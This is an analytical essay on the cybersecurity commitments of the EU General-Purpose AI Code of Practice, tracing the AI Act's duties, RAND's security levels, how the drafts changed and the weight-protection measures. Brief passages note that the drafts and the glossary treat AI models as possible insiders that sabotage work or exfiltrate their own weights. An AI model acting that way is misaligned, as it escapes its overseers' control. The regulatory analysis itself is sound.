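# Security Commitments in the EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice: Co-regulation from Drafting to Enforcement

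## The AI Act's security duty and the idea of co-regulation

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code) is a set of voluntary commitments for companies that develop general-purpose AI models, the kind of model that runs chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Independent experts wrote it, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, published it on 10 July 2025. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Companies that sign the Code (signatories) can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, which binds companies whether or not they sign. The safety and security chapter applies only to developers of the most advanced models. Part of it covers protecting those models from theft, unauthorised access and unauthorised release.

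The Act's duties for these companies took effect on 2 August 2025. The Commission's powers to enforce them began a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). On 24 August 2026 the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these companies, sent its first formal requests for information, which the lawyer Andreas Mätzler describes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. For the first year, then, companies had legal obligations but no immediate prospect of a fine. This makes the Code a useful case for studying how much firms do voluntarily and how much they do because they expect enforcement later.

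### What there is to steal

The AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays "significant generality", competently performs a wide range of distinct tasks, and can go into many different products. The company that develops such a model and places it on the EU market is its provider. The model consists of a fairly short program and a very long list of numbers, called the model weights. Training repeatedly adjusts these numbers until the model does better on its training data. The weights hold what the model has learned, so anyone who copies them has the model.

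A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a consumer hard drive. Producing those weights takes thousands of specialised chips and months of work, and a thief who has the file and enough hardware to run it avoids nearly all of that expense.

Paying customers usually reach a commercial model through the provider's servers, where the provider can filter requests, keep logs and close accounts. A thief who has the weights can run the model without these controls, and the provider cannot recall the copy. With a little further training, at a small fraction of the original cost, the thief can also remove the model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests.

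The harm from a model's theft depends on what the model can do. Losing a model that writes passable marketing copy is a commercial loss, but the theft of one that finds unknown flaws in widely used software endangers the public. By late 2026 this worry was no longer hypothetical. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter to EU leaders whose signatories argue that the latest models have acquired dangerous cyberattack capabilities. The Act follows the same logic by applying its security duty only to the top tier of models.

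### Which models the duty covers

The Act calls that tier general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk" (systemic-risk models, for short). In its questions and answers on the Act, the European Commission describes systemic risks as risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models at any given time, or from other models with an equivalent impact.

Under Article 51, a model belongs in the tier if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or if the Commission designates it as having equivalent capabilities or impact. The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. It considers criteria listed in an annex, including the number of weights, the training data and the number of business users.

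High-impact capabilities are hard to measure and open to dispute, so Article 51 of the Act adds a presumption that a model has them once its training computation exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps, such as an addition or a multiplication). Engineers estimate the total for a standard language model as 6 × N × D, where N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. By that formula, a model with 100 billion weights reaches the threshold after about 17 trillion tokens. Ten thousand chips that each sustain 4 × 10^14 operations a second would reach it in 29 days.

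A compute threshold is useful because a company can tell whether its model will meet it before training ends, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do. Article 52, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V*, therefore requires the provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that it will. If the provider doesn't, the Commission can designate the model anyway. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains that a provider can challenge the presumption by trying to show from the model's capabilities that it poses no systemic risk despite its size.

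In April 2026 Bertuzzi reported, in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, that tens of models would probably pass the outdated 10^25 threshold in the coming months, and that the Commission had not committed to an update despite urging from experts and EU governments. Article 51 empowers the Commission to change the threshold as technology advances, but the figure was still 10^25 in the 27 July 2026 version of the European Commission's *Article 51*. As training gets cheaper, the security duty reaches companies well behind the frontier, whose weights a foreign intelligence service may not want, and the same legal wording has to suit both them and the leaders.

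### Twenty-two words on security

Article 55(1), reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, places four duties on providers of systemic-risk models. They must evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave). They must assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level. They must track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay. They must also "ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its "physical infrastructure".

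The Act states that last duty in twenty-two words, and its meaning depends almost entirely on "adequate". Article 55 does not specify which attackers the protection must be adequate against. Measures that keep out opportunistic criminals might barely slow a state intelligence service, and defending against the latter costs far more because it may require isolated networks, vetted staff and purpose-built hardware. Unlike the evaluation duty, the cybersecurity duty does not refer to the state of the art, and Article 55 contains no test by which an outsider could tell adequate protection from inadequate.

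The Act's recitals help somewhat. These are the explanatory paragraphs at the front of an EU law, which guide its interpretation but create no obligations. *Recital 115* lists the dangers that providers should consider: accidental leakage of the model, unauthorised releases, circumvention of safety measures, cyberattacks, unauthorised access and model theft. It also lists what to secure (weights, algorithms, servers and data sets) and by what means, such as operational security measures, cybersecurity policies, and controls on digital and physical access. The legislators plainly had stolen weights in mind, but they wrote only that protection "could be facilitated" by these measures, which should be "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks involved". The recital does not specify whether providers need to guard against spies.

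It is also unclear when the security duty begins. Recital 115 calls for protection along the entire model lifecycle, "if appropriate", and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) date that lifecycle from the start of the large pre-training run, the first and most expensive phase of training. Yet the Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. A company that keeps its strongest model for its own researchers can therefore argue that the duty does not cover that model, even though its weights may be the ones a thief would most want. The duty's scope is clearer once a model is on the market. Under the European Commission's *Recital 114*, the duty applies whether the provider offers the model by itself or inside another product.

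The security duty also fits awkwardly with providers that deliberately publish their weights, because weights that anyone can download cannot be stolen, and recital 115 concerns releases that the provider did not authorise. But open publication brings no general exemption. The Act exempts providers of openly licensed models from some duties, such as appointing a representative in the EU, but not if the model poses systemic risk, as the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

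### How a code fills the gap

Legislators left the detail to codes of practice because attack methods change faster than the EU can amend a law, and because companies know things that officials do not, such as where the weights are stored, how many employees can access them and which defences slow research down. Under Article 56, as reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, the AI Office encourages and facilitates the drafting of codes. It can invite providers and national authorities to take part, and civil society, industry, academics and independent experts can support the work. The codes should cover at least the duties in Articles 53 and 55, set out clear objectives and contain measures for reaching them. Participants should report regularly on what they have done.

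Article 56 also lists four issues for a code to cover. Two concern documentation and the summary of training data, and two concern the identification and management of systemic risks. Cybersecurity is not on the list and is covered only through the general reference to Article 55, which left the Code's drafters wide freedom over how demanding to make the security commitments.

A company that signs the Code gains a way to demonstrate compliance, because Article 55(2) lets providers rely on a code until a harmonised standard appears. Harmonised standards are technical standards that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A provider that follows neither a code nor a standard must show "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses. Refusing the Code therefore leaves the duty in place but changes the burden of proof, since the provider must build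 its own case that its security is adequate and persuade a regulator that has already endorsed the Code. The European Commission records in its *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act* that it and the member states confirmed the Code as an adequate voluntary tool.

The advantage is limited, because a signatory can still be in breach of Article 55. The regulator starts by assuming that a company has obeyed the law if it complies with a harmonised standard, but a code creates no such "presumption of conformity". EU legislators made this explicit in July 2026 in the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law amending the Act, whose recital 41 describes codes of practice as having "limited legal effect". The same law removed the Commission's power to formally approve a code and give it general validity across the EU, but the Commission must still publish an assessment of whether a code is adequate.

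### Between self-regulation and direct regulation

Lawyers and political scientists call this kind of arrangement co-regulation. The law sets binding aims, and private parties help write or apply the detailed rules under public supervision. The EU institutions defined the term in their December 2003 Interinstitutional Agreement on better law-making. Under that definition, a legislative act entrusts "parties which are recognised in the field", such as companies, trade unions, non-governmental organisations or associations, with achieving its objectives. The agreement required the act to set out how far co-regulation could go and what would follow if a party did not comply or the arrangement failed.

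Self-regulation, in the same agreement, means that companies or associations adopt common guidelines among themselves and for themselves. A near example in AI security is the promise that seven American companies, including Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, made to the White House in July 2023 to invest in cybersecurity and in safeguards against insiders to protect unreleased model weights. It was not self-regulation in the purest form, because a government brokered it, but no statute made it binding and a company that broke it risked embarrassment at most. Under direct regulation, by contrast, public authorities write the rules themselves and punish breaches. The two-week deadline for notifying the Commission of a systemic-risk model, which companies cannot negotiate, is a rule of that kind.

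The Code belongs between the two, though it fits the 2003 definition loosely. Independent experts drafted it, whereas in the classic model industry associations negotiate for their members. Each company decides for itself whether to sign, and the duty applies either way. The 2003 agreement also ruled out co-regulation where fundamental rights or important political choices were at stake, and the AI Act's definition of systemic risk expressly includes harm to fundamental rights. A new agreement replaced the 2003 one in 2016, so the exclusion is no longer binding, but the concern behind it remains that questions of public safety may be decided by whoever has the most expertise and the most to lose from a strict answer.

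In practice, that worry is about verification. Signatories of the open letter that Uuk summarises complain that the most demanding obligations for these companies rest on the companies' own declarations, and they want the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations. Self-declaration is especially unreliable for security, because a company that has never noticed a theft may have excellent defences or may have failed to detect one.

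### When firms cooperate

Two bodies of theory try to explain why a company would put real effort into an arrangement like this one. The first concerns how a regulator behaves once rules exist. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the American legal scholar Ian Ayres and the Australian criminologist John Braithwaite proposed the enforcement pyramid. The regulator starts at the base with every firm, using persuasion and advice. Only if a firm refuses to cooperate does the regulator move up to warnings, then fines, then criminal penalties, and finally the loss of the firm's licence to operate. It moves back down when the firm reforms.

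The design assumes that managers have different motives. Some comply because they think it is right, and a regulator that starts with punishment alienates them. Others comply only when it serves their interests, and will exploit a regulator that relies only on persuasion. Since the regulator cannot tell in advance which kind it faces, it should start with persuasion and make clear that it can escalate. Ayres and Braithwaite predict that firms cooperate most at the base when the sanctions at the top are severe and the steps between are usable. The intermediate steps matter because a regulator that can only close a company down will hardly ever dare to do so, and companies know that. The signatories of the November 2026 open letter proposed something similar when they called on the EU to use the "full escalation ladder", from evaluations up to fines and removal from the market.

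If the pyramid applies to the Code, willing firms will comply in a year without sanctions, while calculating firms will do as little as they can. Once the regulator can impose sanctions, cooperation should improve even before it fines anyone. A lack of fines is therefore weak evidence of how well the regulator is working, because an effective regulator and an inactive one can both go years without imposing any. It is more informative to see whether a company changes its conduct after a mild step, such as a request for documents.

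Ayres and Braithwaite also described "enforced self-regulation", in which each firm writes its own rules, the state approves them, and breaking them is an offence. The Code partly resembles this, since each signatory states for itself which attackers its security is meant to stop, but the legal offence is still a breach of the Act rather than of the signatory's own rules.

The other body of theory starts earlier, when firms decide whether to make commitments at all. In *Games Real Actors Play* (1997), the German political scientist Fritz Scharpf described negotiations in the "shadow of hierarchy", such as those between officials from different ministries who know that a superior could settle the matter for them. That knowledge discourages stalling and bad faith, and it changes what each side will accept, because failing to agree no longer preserves the status quo. Scharpf's account predicts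 that private parties will make concessions up to roughly the point where the deal is as bad for them as the decision they would otherwise face.

Adrienne Héritier and Sandra Eckert applied the idea to European industry in *New Modes of Governance in the Shadow of Hierarchy* (2008), a study of voluntary environmental commitments in the plastics and paper industries. They argue that firms regulate themselves when public authorities credibly threaten legislation that would cost the firms more than the voluntary scheme. If the threat is vague, or the legislature looks too divided to act, firms have less reason to make commitments or to keep working to meet them.

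With the Code the shadow falls differently. The plastics and paper companies could hope to avert a law, whereas AI companies already had one. What hung over them was the Commission's reserve power to write common rules itself if no adequate code emerged and, after that, its power to investigate and fine. A company deciding whether to sign could reason as follows. Let A be the extra cost of doing what the Code requires, compared with what the company would do anyway. Let F be the cost of a penalty, including the damage to its reputation, and let p_out and p_in be the chances of incurring one outside the Code and inside it. On these terms alone, signing pays if

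A < (p_out − p_in) × F

If the Code costs a company an extra €20 million and signing lowers its risk of a penalty by ten percentage points, signing is worthwhile only if the penalty exceeds €200 million. The formula leaves out politics, principle and customers' opinions, all of which may matter more than the financial calculation. But it shows that a signature isn't always evidence that the shadow of hierarchy influenced a company. A is close to zero for a company that already protects its model weights as the Code requires, so it will sign even if it thinks enforcement is a distant prospect.

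Who signs the Code is still the easiest thing to observe, and refusals may be more informative than signatures. A company might refuse because complying would be expensive, because it doubts that the Commission will act, or because it sells too little in Europe for the Code to matter. These motives are likely to lead to different behaviour later. Once the Commission starts to act, a company that stayed out only because it doubted enforcement is likely to reconsider, while one with little European business will probably still stay out.

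A signatory influenced by the Code should write down security aims that it had not stated before, tighten its controls, or report incidents it would earlier have kept to itself. Outsiders can read what companies publish but rarely see the controls themselves, so the evidence will be better for documents than for controls.

The hardest question is what changes when sanctions become available. A burst of activity by companies around 2 August 2026 would suggest that the prospect of fines mattered. The absence of a burst would be weaker evidence that it did not, because the date had been public since 2024 and a prudent company would have prepared in advance. Comparing companies as well as dates helps, particularly if it shows whether those that had held back acted at all once the AI Office could demand answers.

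## September 2024 to July 2025: how the drafts set the level of security

The AI Office left thirteen outside experts to work out what "adequate" security means. It appointed them as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2024). One group dealt with transparency and copyright. The other three dealt with how to assess systemic risk, how to reduce it by technical means, and how companies should govern it. The technical group handled security. Its chair was Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks. Its vice-chairs were Daniel Privitera, who runs a Berlin think tank on AI policy, and Nitarshan Rajkumar, a Cambridge researcher who had advised the British government on AI.

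About 1,000 participants, including companies, academics and campaign groups, commented on their work. The first plenary met on 30 September 2024 and the working groups began in October. Participants had most of their influence through written comments. The chairs' opening statement to the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* counts 427 submissions to an initial consultation, 354 on the first draft and 336 on the second. The first draft came out on 14 November 2024, and the *First Draft General Purpose AI Code of Practice Survey* (2024) gave participants only until noon on 28 November to comment on it measure by measure.

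From 23 October 2024, the chairs also held separate workshops for providers, the companies that would have to apply the Code (European Audiovisual Observatory, 2025).

### RAND's five levels

The drafters borrowed their scale for security from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the American non-profit research organisation RAND (2024). The report sorts attacks into five categories of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, according to the skill, money, time and infrastructure behind them. It also defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each as the protection a system needs to stop the matching category of attack.

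| Level | Attacks the system can probably stop | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts (OC1) | Hobbyists, and hackers who attack at random |
| SL2 | Professional opportunistic efforts (OC2) | Individual professional hackers, and capable groups pursuing a low-priority target |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insider threats (OC3) | Well-known criminal groups, well-funded terrorists, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
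| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions (OC4) | Many intelligence agencies and the leading state-sponsored groups |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the top institutions (OC5) | The most advanced states, when they badly want something |

To build the scale, the researchers interviewed 32 experts, 14 of whom worked at frontier AI companies. They listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to bribing staff, and estimated from 1 to 5 how feasible each would be for each category of attacker. They generally assigned a defence against a method to the lowest level whose attackers could realistically use that method. Eight of the 38 methods were probably infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5, which partly explains why SL4 requires so much more than SL3. The experts also agreed far more about what the first three categories could do than about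 the last two, so SL3 was the highest level that a drafter could justify by pointing to a fairly well understood threat.

Each level has a definition and a benchmark. The definition describes the result, which at SL3 is a system that can probably stop an OC3 attack. The benchmark lists the measures that RAND estimated to be the minimum for achieving that result. At SL3, these include letting staff reach the weights only through software that makes copying difficult, having an elite outside team regularly try to break in, and protecting the system with two independent layers of security. RAND warned that its benchmarks were neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. The drafters moved between the definition and the benchmark as they revised the Code, and much of the argument about how strict the drafts were depends on which of the two the drafters meant.

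### From no stated level to a required minimum

The first draft covered safety and security in a single measure. Participants asked for more concrete mitigations, so the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published in December 2024, specified a security level for the first time. Signatories would have to protect unreleased weights against "highly motivated and well-resourced non-state actors", including insiders, "in line with the RAND SL3 benchmark". If they expected states to try to steal the weights, the draft "encouraged" them to go to SL4 or above. The chairs said they believed SL3 was appropriate and anticipated feedback on it.

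Taken literally, the draft was demanding. RAND's SL3 benchmark includes everything in SL1 and SL2, so a signatory would have had to follow three lists of measures. Signatories also had to follow the draft's own lists, and the draft proposed a performance indicator under which 100% of the copies and versions of unreleased weights would have these protections.

The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published in March 2025, made the required security level firmer but gave signatories more freedom in how to reach it. Signatories now had to "meet at least the RAND SL3 security goal or equivalent", a minimum that the chairs repeated in five separate measures. The chairs also replaced "benchmark" with "goal", reduced the lists of measures to "illustrative examples", and removed the performance indicators. A company could choose its own methods as long as the result would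 stop an OC3 attacker.

The drafts therefore required at least SL3, in substance from December 2024 and explicitly from March 2025. This requirement never bound any company, because nobody could sign a draft.

The third draft also went furthest on attacks by states. It replaced encouragement with an obligation, under which signatories "shall advance research on and implement" security in line with at least SL4 if they could reasonably foresee OC4 attackers. This would have been hard to apply. In an example elsewhere in the draft, meant only to illustrate a format, the chairs described SL4 mitigations as ones that "do not yet exist" and were still being researched. A company that admitted it was a likely target for an intelligence agency would therefore have committed itself to defences that nobody yet had, but it would have had to meet only SL3 if it claimed not to foresee such an attack.

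In an addition unrelated to the level of security, the third draft treated AI models themselves as potential insiders that might sabotage a company's work or remove their own weights from secure storage (self-exfiltration). The chairs said they wanted to account for models going rogue while the company was using them internally.

### What the final text altered and what it kept

The Code published by the Commission on 10 July 2025 no longer included SL3 in its security commitment. Under Measure 6.1 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, each signatory defines its own Security Goal, stating which attackers its security is intended to stop. When a signatory describes its security to the AI Office, it must explain how far its measures align with international standards or with guidance, and the Code still cites RAND's report as an example of such guidance.

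| | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final text, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum level | RAND's SL3 benchmark | RAND's SL3 goal, or equivalent | A Security Goal that covers at least the attackers named in Measure 6.1 |
| Attacks by states | SL4 encouraged if expected | SL4 required if reasonably foreseeable | Part of the Security Goal if expected |
| Listed measures | Required | Illustrative | Required, unless an alternative achieves the same objective |
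| What signatories protect | Weights and associated assets | Weights and associated assets | Weights |

Measure 6.1 limits companies' choice of attackers. It requires a Security Goal to specify the relevant attackers, "including non-state external threats, insider threats, and other expected threat actors". The glossary at the end of the chapter defines "including" as introducing the minimum that a term requires. A Security Goal that left out criminal hackers or insiders would therefore fail to meet the measure.

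The glossary also defines the strength of those outside attackers. "Non-state external threats" are operations roughly comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals spending several months and up to €1 million on the attack, with major attack infrastructure already in place but no existing access to the target. RAND's OC3, the category that SL3 is supposed to stop, uses the same figures in dollars. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reproduces RAND's definition of OC2, the category below, as one capable person with several weeks, up to $10,000, some personal infrastructure and no existing access. The Code's glossary follows the same template, with OC3's values. At the July 2025 exchange rate, the switch to euros raised the budget by about a sixth.

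RAND classifies an operation by its capability, whoever runs it, while the glossary covers only non-state actors. A ten-person team from a foreign intelligence service with a budget of €1 million would fall within OC3 but outside the glossary's definition. This difference is unlikely to matter much in practice, because defences that stop a non-state team should also stop a state team with the same tools.

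The European Commission's final text has a separate entry for insiders, whom RAND places in OC3. The entry covers senior managers, disgruntled employees, industrial spies who have infiltrated the company, and models that remove their own weights. The weakest Security Goal that a signatory can adopt therefore still lists roughly the same attackers as SL3, so by that measure the standard did not fall.

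The final text made the required level of security harder to check. SL3 came with a public list of measures that an outsider could compare with a company's practice, even after the third draft made the list optional. Under the final text, the AI Office has to assess each company's argument that its security meets the Goal it set for itself. The company also writes the criteria for deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable. SL3 was never a precise test, though. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* points out that RAND's levels describe what a system can "likely" thwart without giving a probability.

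The final text is weaker than the third draft on attacks by states. A signatory that expects such attacks must still include them in its Goal, but the Code drops the third draft's reference to SL4 and its request that signatories advance research on stronger defences. The Code also does not specify what happens if a company says it does not expect a state attack. The AI Office would have some basis for challenging that claim, because the Goal must take account of the current and expected capabilities of the company's models. For example, a company whose model is unusually good at finding software flaws would struggle to argue that no intelligence agency wants it.

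The clearest reduction is in what signatories must protect. Both drafts covered "associated assets" as well as weights, and the third draft defined these assets as any information critical to training, such as algorithmic insights, training data and code. The specific protections in the final text cover only weights, although the glossary still mentions "associated assets" in its definition of exfiltration.

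This is a significant loss if the know-how behind a model is worth as much to a thief as the model itself. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Someone who stole those techniques could save years of work and build models that the victim had never trained. But techniques are much harder to protect than weights, because they are spread across code, documents and chat messages, and an employee can give one away in conversation.

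RAND's 2024 report did not cover the protection of algorithms and training data, so the drafts were applying SL3 to assets RAND had not designed it for. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues did not propose a separate set of five levels for algorithmic insights until 2026, a year after the Code was finished. In 2025 a signatory would have had little guidance on what SL3 meant for ideas that researchers held in memory.

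The final text is stricter than the third draft on the listed measures. An appendix sets out security objectives with a default measure for each, and a signatory that departs from a default must use an alternative that achieves the same objective and justify it to the AI Office. However, the final text lets a company phase in its security as a model becomes more capable, whereas the second draft applied the full set of measures to every version from before training began.

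### The deadline and the alternative to a code

Article 56(9) of the AI Act called for codes to be ready by 2 May 2025. If a code could not be finalised by 2 August 2025, or if the AI Office found it inadequate, the Commission could impose common rules for the duties in Articles 53 and 55. It would do so through an implementing act, a binding measure on which a committee of member-state representatives votes. The chairs finished the Code on 10 July 2025, ten weeks after the first date and 23 days before the second.

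This power cast the shadow of hierarchy that Scharpf described, but providers could not easily compare the Code with the Commission's own rules, because nobody knew what those rules would be. Article 56(9) allowed the Commission to act but did not oblige it to. To do so, it would have needed the support of enough governments and would have had to write detailed technical rules with a small staff. In their statement accompanying the final text, the chairs urged the Commission to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people.

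Companies had some reason to think that the alternative to the Code was delay rather than stricter rules. On 3 July 2025, a week before publication, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the French AI developer Mistral, publicly asked the Commission to pause key parts of the Act for two years. The Commission did not pause the general-purpose rules, but the request suggests that many firms did not regard the August date as fixed. If providers doubted the threat of stricter rules, they would have made fewer concessions.

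The deadline also put pressure on the drafters. Nine months' work would have been wasted if the AI Office judged the Code inadequate, and nearly wasted if no major provider signed it. Providers could threaten not to sign. Meta made this threat in February 2025, when its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said that the company would not sign the Code as it then stood and called its requirements unworkable.

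The chairs were also unsure how many companies they were writing for. In the second draft, they assumed there would be only a few systemic-risk models and providers, and warned that they might have to introduce a more detailed system of tiers if this proved wrong. By March 2025, information from the AI Office seemed to confirm the assumption. In July, the chairs said they had drafted the chapter for about 5 to 15 providers, but also cited estimates that hundreds of models would cross the Act's compute threshold within a few years.

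The number matters for security because stopping an OC3 attack costs a small company as much as a large one. Google can easily afford an elite team of outside hackers to test its defences, but a start-up that has just crossed the threshold may not be able to. The final text partly addresses this by exempting any model less capable than one whose weights are already free to download. Stealing such a model would give criminals little that they could not already get. A small company whose model is better than anything openly available is not exempt and, like Google, has to plan for an attack by ten professionals.

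### Who obtained which change

In notes attached to the second and third drafts, the chairs explained what they had changed and why. They wrote that they introduced SL3 because feedback called for more concrete mitigations, and that they replaced listed measures with an outcome because feedback called the text too prescriptive. Feedback about proportionality led them to let signatories prioritise the riskiest models. The chairs did not say who made any of these requests. Requests for concrete rules may have come from companies as well as campaigners, since a company's lawyers may prefer a definite list so that they know when they have done enough.

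One participant, HackerOne, claimed credit for part of the security text. The company, which runs programmes that pay outsiders for finding security flaws, wrote in *The EU’s GPAI Code of Practice Highlights A Security-Centered Approach to AI* that it had recommended red-teaming (authorised mock attacks), vulnerability disclosure and bug bounties, and that the final Code reflected many of its recommendations. All three appear in the Code, but they were also in the second draft, and RAND had included red-teaming and bug bounties in its SL2 benchmark in 2024. The drafters could easily have included them without hearing from HackerOne.

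The removal of SL3, the most important change, is the least explained. No note accompanies the final security commitment. The chairs' statement refers to "difficult trade-offs" and "challenging legal constraints", but does not link either to SL3.

Lobbying is one possible explanation. In April 2025, between the third draft and the final text, Bloomberg reported that the US Mission to the EU had written to the Commission to oppose adopting the Code in its existing form. In the same month, the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained that the provider workshops had given large technology companies privileged access to the chairs. The timing fits, and the companies had the opportunity. But the American letter, as reported, objected to the Code as a whole, and Kaplan's complaint two months earlier was similarly broad. Neither shows that anyone asked for SL3 to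 be removed. If the lobbying aimed to lower the level of security, it achieved little, since the glossary reintroduced the same attackers, but companies did avoid a public benchmark and an obligation to reach SL4, which may have been their main aim.

The legal explanation accounts for more of the changes. CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* describes the AI Act as a product-safety law that relies heavily on harmonised standards. A report by an American research organisation is an awkward substitute for such a standard, particularly since RAND warned against treating its benchmarks as one. The final commitment also follows the wording of Article 55 much more closely than the drafts did. That article does not mention algorithms or training data, which would explain why the drafters dropped "associated assets" along with SL3. But Recital 115 does mention them, so the drafters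 could have kept "associated assets", and legal caution alone cannot account for the removal.

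## July 2025: what the final text requires

The final text deals with security in one commitment, two measures and an appendix of about two pages. Commitment 6 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) begins with the Act's phrase "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" and adds a test that Article 55 lacks. Protection is adequate if it keeps the systemic risks from theft, unauthorised access and unauthorised release at an acceptable level.

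Each signatory decides what level of risk is acceptable, but must do so in advance. Under Measure 4.1, it defines tiers for each main systemic risk based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that its current model has not reached. Its Framework, which sets out how it manages risk across its models, describes the security it will need at each tier. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, considers the timing critical because a company that has already fixed its thresholds cannot simply relax them when it wants to launch. A signatory can still revise its Framework, but it must send the AI Office the new version within five business days of approving it, with a log of what it changed and why.

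Commitment 6 also makes it clearer when protection has to start. Under the Act, a company could argue that the duty does not cover an unreleased model. Signatories commit to protection "along the entire model lifecycle", which, under a recital to the chapter, includes development before a model goes on the market. But the chapter uses the Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model, so a company could still argue that the commitment does not cover a model it never intends to sell.

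### The Security Goal and how to meet it

Measure 6.1 lets each signatory write its own Security Goal, as long as the Goal covers insiders and the well-funded criminal teams that the glossary describes. The Goal only has to name attackers. It need not state how confident the signatory is of stopping them or how long its defences should hold, so two companies with identical Goals could have very different levels of protection.

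Measure 6.2 then requires security measures that meet the Goal, "including" those in Appendix 4. The glossary's definition of "including" makes the appendix a minimum, so a signatory must add other measures if its Goal covers attackers that the listed ones would not stop.

A signatory may replace any of the appendix's default measures with an equivalent. For example, a company that trains its models in a rented data centre cannot decide who enters the building, so it would have to obtain equivalent protection through its contract with the owner. Samwald and colleagues explain the policy in a recital, which says that if a provider can show that another method is at least as secure and more efficient, the method advances the state of the art and other companies should consider adopting it.

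Measure 6.2 also lets a signatory introduce security in stages as a model becomes more capable. Early in training, a model can do very little, so its weights are worth little to a thief. Staging means researchers do not have to work under full security from the start, but it depends on the company knowing what the model can do. A model may acquire an ability before anyone tests for it, and by then copies of its weights may be on poorly protected machines. The Framework must include an estimate of when the company will have a model in the next risk tier, which helps somewhat.

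The AI Office made its own allowance for delay in the European Commission's *General FAQ* (2025), which accepts that signatories may need time to carry out the Code in full and gives the cybersecurity measures of Commitment 6 as its example.

### The five parts of Appendix 4

Appendix 4 contains 25 objectives, and five of the default measures apply only "as appropriate". The glossary defines "appropriate" as "suitable and necessary" for assessing or reducing systemic risk, so the phrase gives companies less freedom than it seems to. A signatory that skips one of these measures should be able to argue that the risk does not call for it, and cost alone is a poor argument. Much of the remaining freedom comes from words such as "strong", "regular" and "frequent", which the Code does not quantify.

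**General security (Appendix 4.1)** covers the common ways attackers break into any company. Multi-factor authentication stops a thief who has only a password. A "zero trust" network checks every request, even from a computer inside the office, so an intruder who takes over one machine cannot move freely to the next. Filters catch emails that trick staff into opening malicious files, rules on portable drives keep out infected USB sticks, and regular software updates fix known flaws.

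None of these measures is qualified by "as appropriate", but "regular" may prove the weakest word in the list. Attackers can study a published fix to find the flaw it repairs, then attack anyone who has not yet installed it. This used to take scarce expertise. In an October 2026 experiment listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, researchers used GLM-5.3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, on security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users. The model produced working attacks on six releases for roughly $1,000 each. A monthly update is regular but far too slow against an attacker with such a model.

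**Protection of unreleased weights (Appendix 4.2)** covers the weights in storage, transport and use. The Code does not define "unreleased", but the term most naturally means weights that the public cannot download, including those of a chatbot already on sale. The signatory must keep a registry of every device and location that holds a copy. Without one, a company might guard its main servers well but lose the weights from a forgotten backup. The signatory must also control access to those devices and set an alert for any attempt to copy weights to a machine it does not manage.

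Encryption protects the weights if someone steals a disk or intercepts a transfer. The Code requires at least 256-bit security, which means about 10^77 possible keys, far too many to try one by one. An attacker would do better to steal the key, so signatories must keep keys on a Trusted Platform Module, a chip designed to hold secrets. They may decrypt the weights only for legitimate use, and only into memory that loses its contents when the power goes off.

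During use, however, an ordinary computer holds the weights unencrypted, so a system administrator, or malware with an administrator's powers, could read them. With confidential computing, the processor keeps the weights in an isolated area that the rest of the machine cannot read, and it produces a cryptographic proof of which software is running there before it receives the keys. The Code requires confidential computing "as appropriate". That qualifier is probably the most valuable exception in the appendix for companies, since the technique has to work on thousands of linked chips without slowing them much. A company that does not use it still has to show how it otherwise prevents unauthorised access during use.

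The encryption measure also uses "as appropriate", which makes it ambiguous. Signatories must ensure that weights are "always encrypted during transportation and storage as appropriate", and a lawyer could stress either "always" or "as appropriate". The last measure in this part restricts entry to data centres and other sensitive workplaces and requires regular inspections for unauthorised people and devices.

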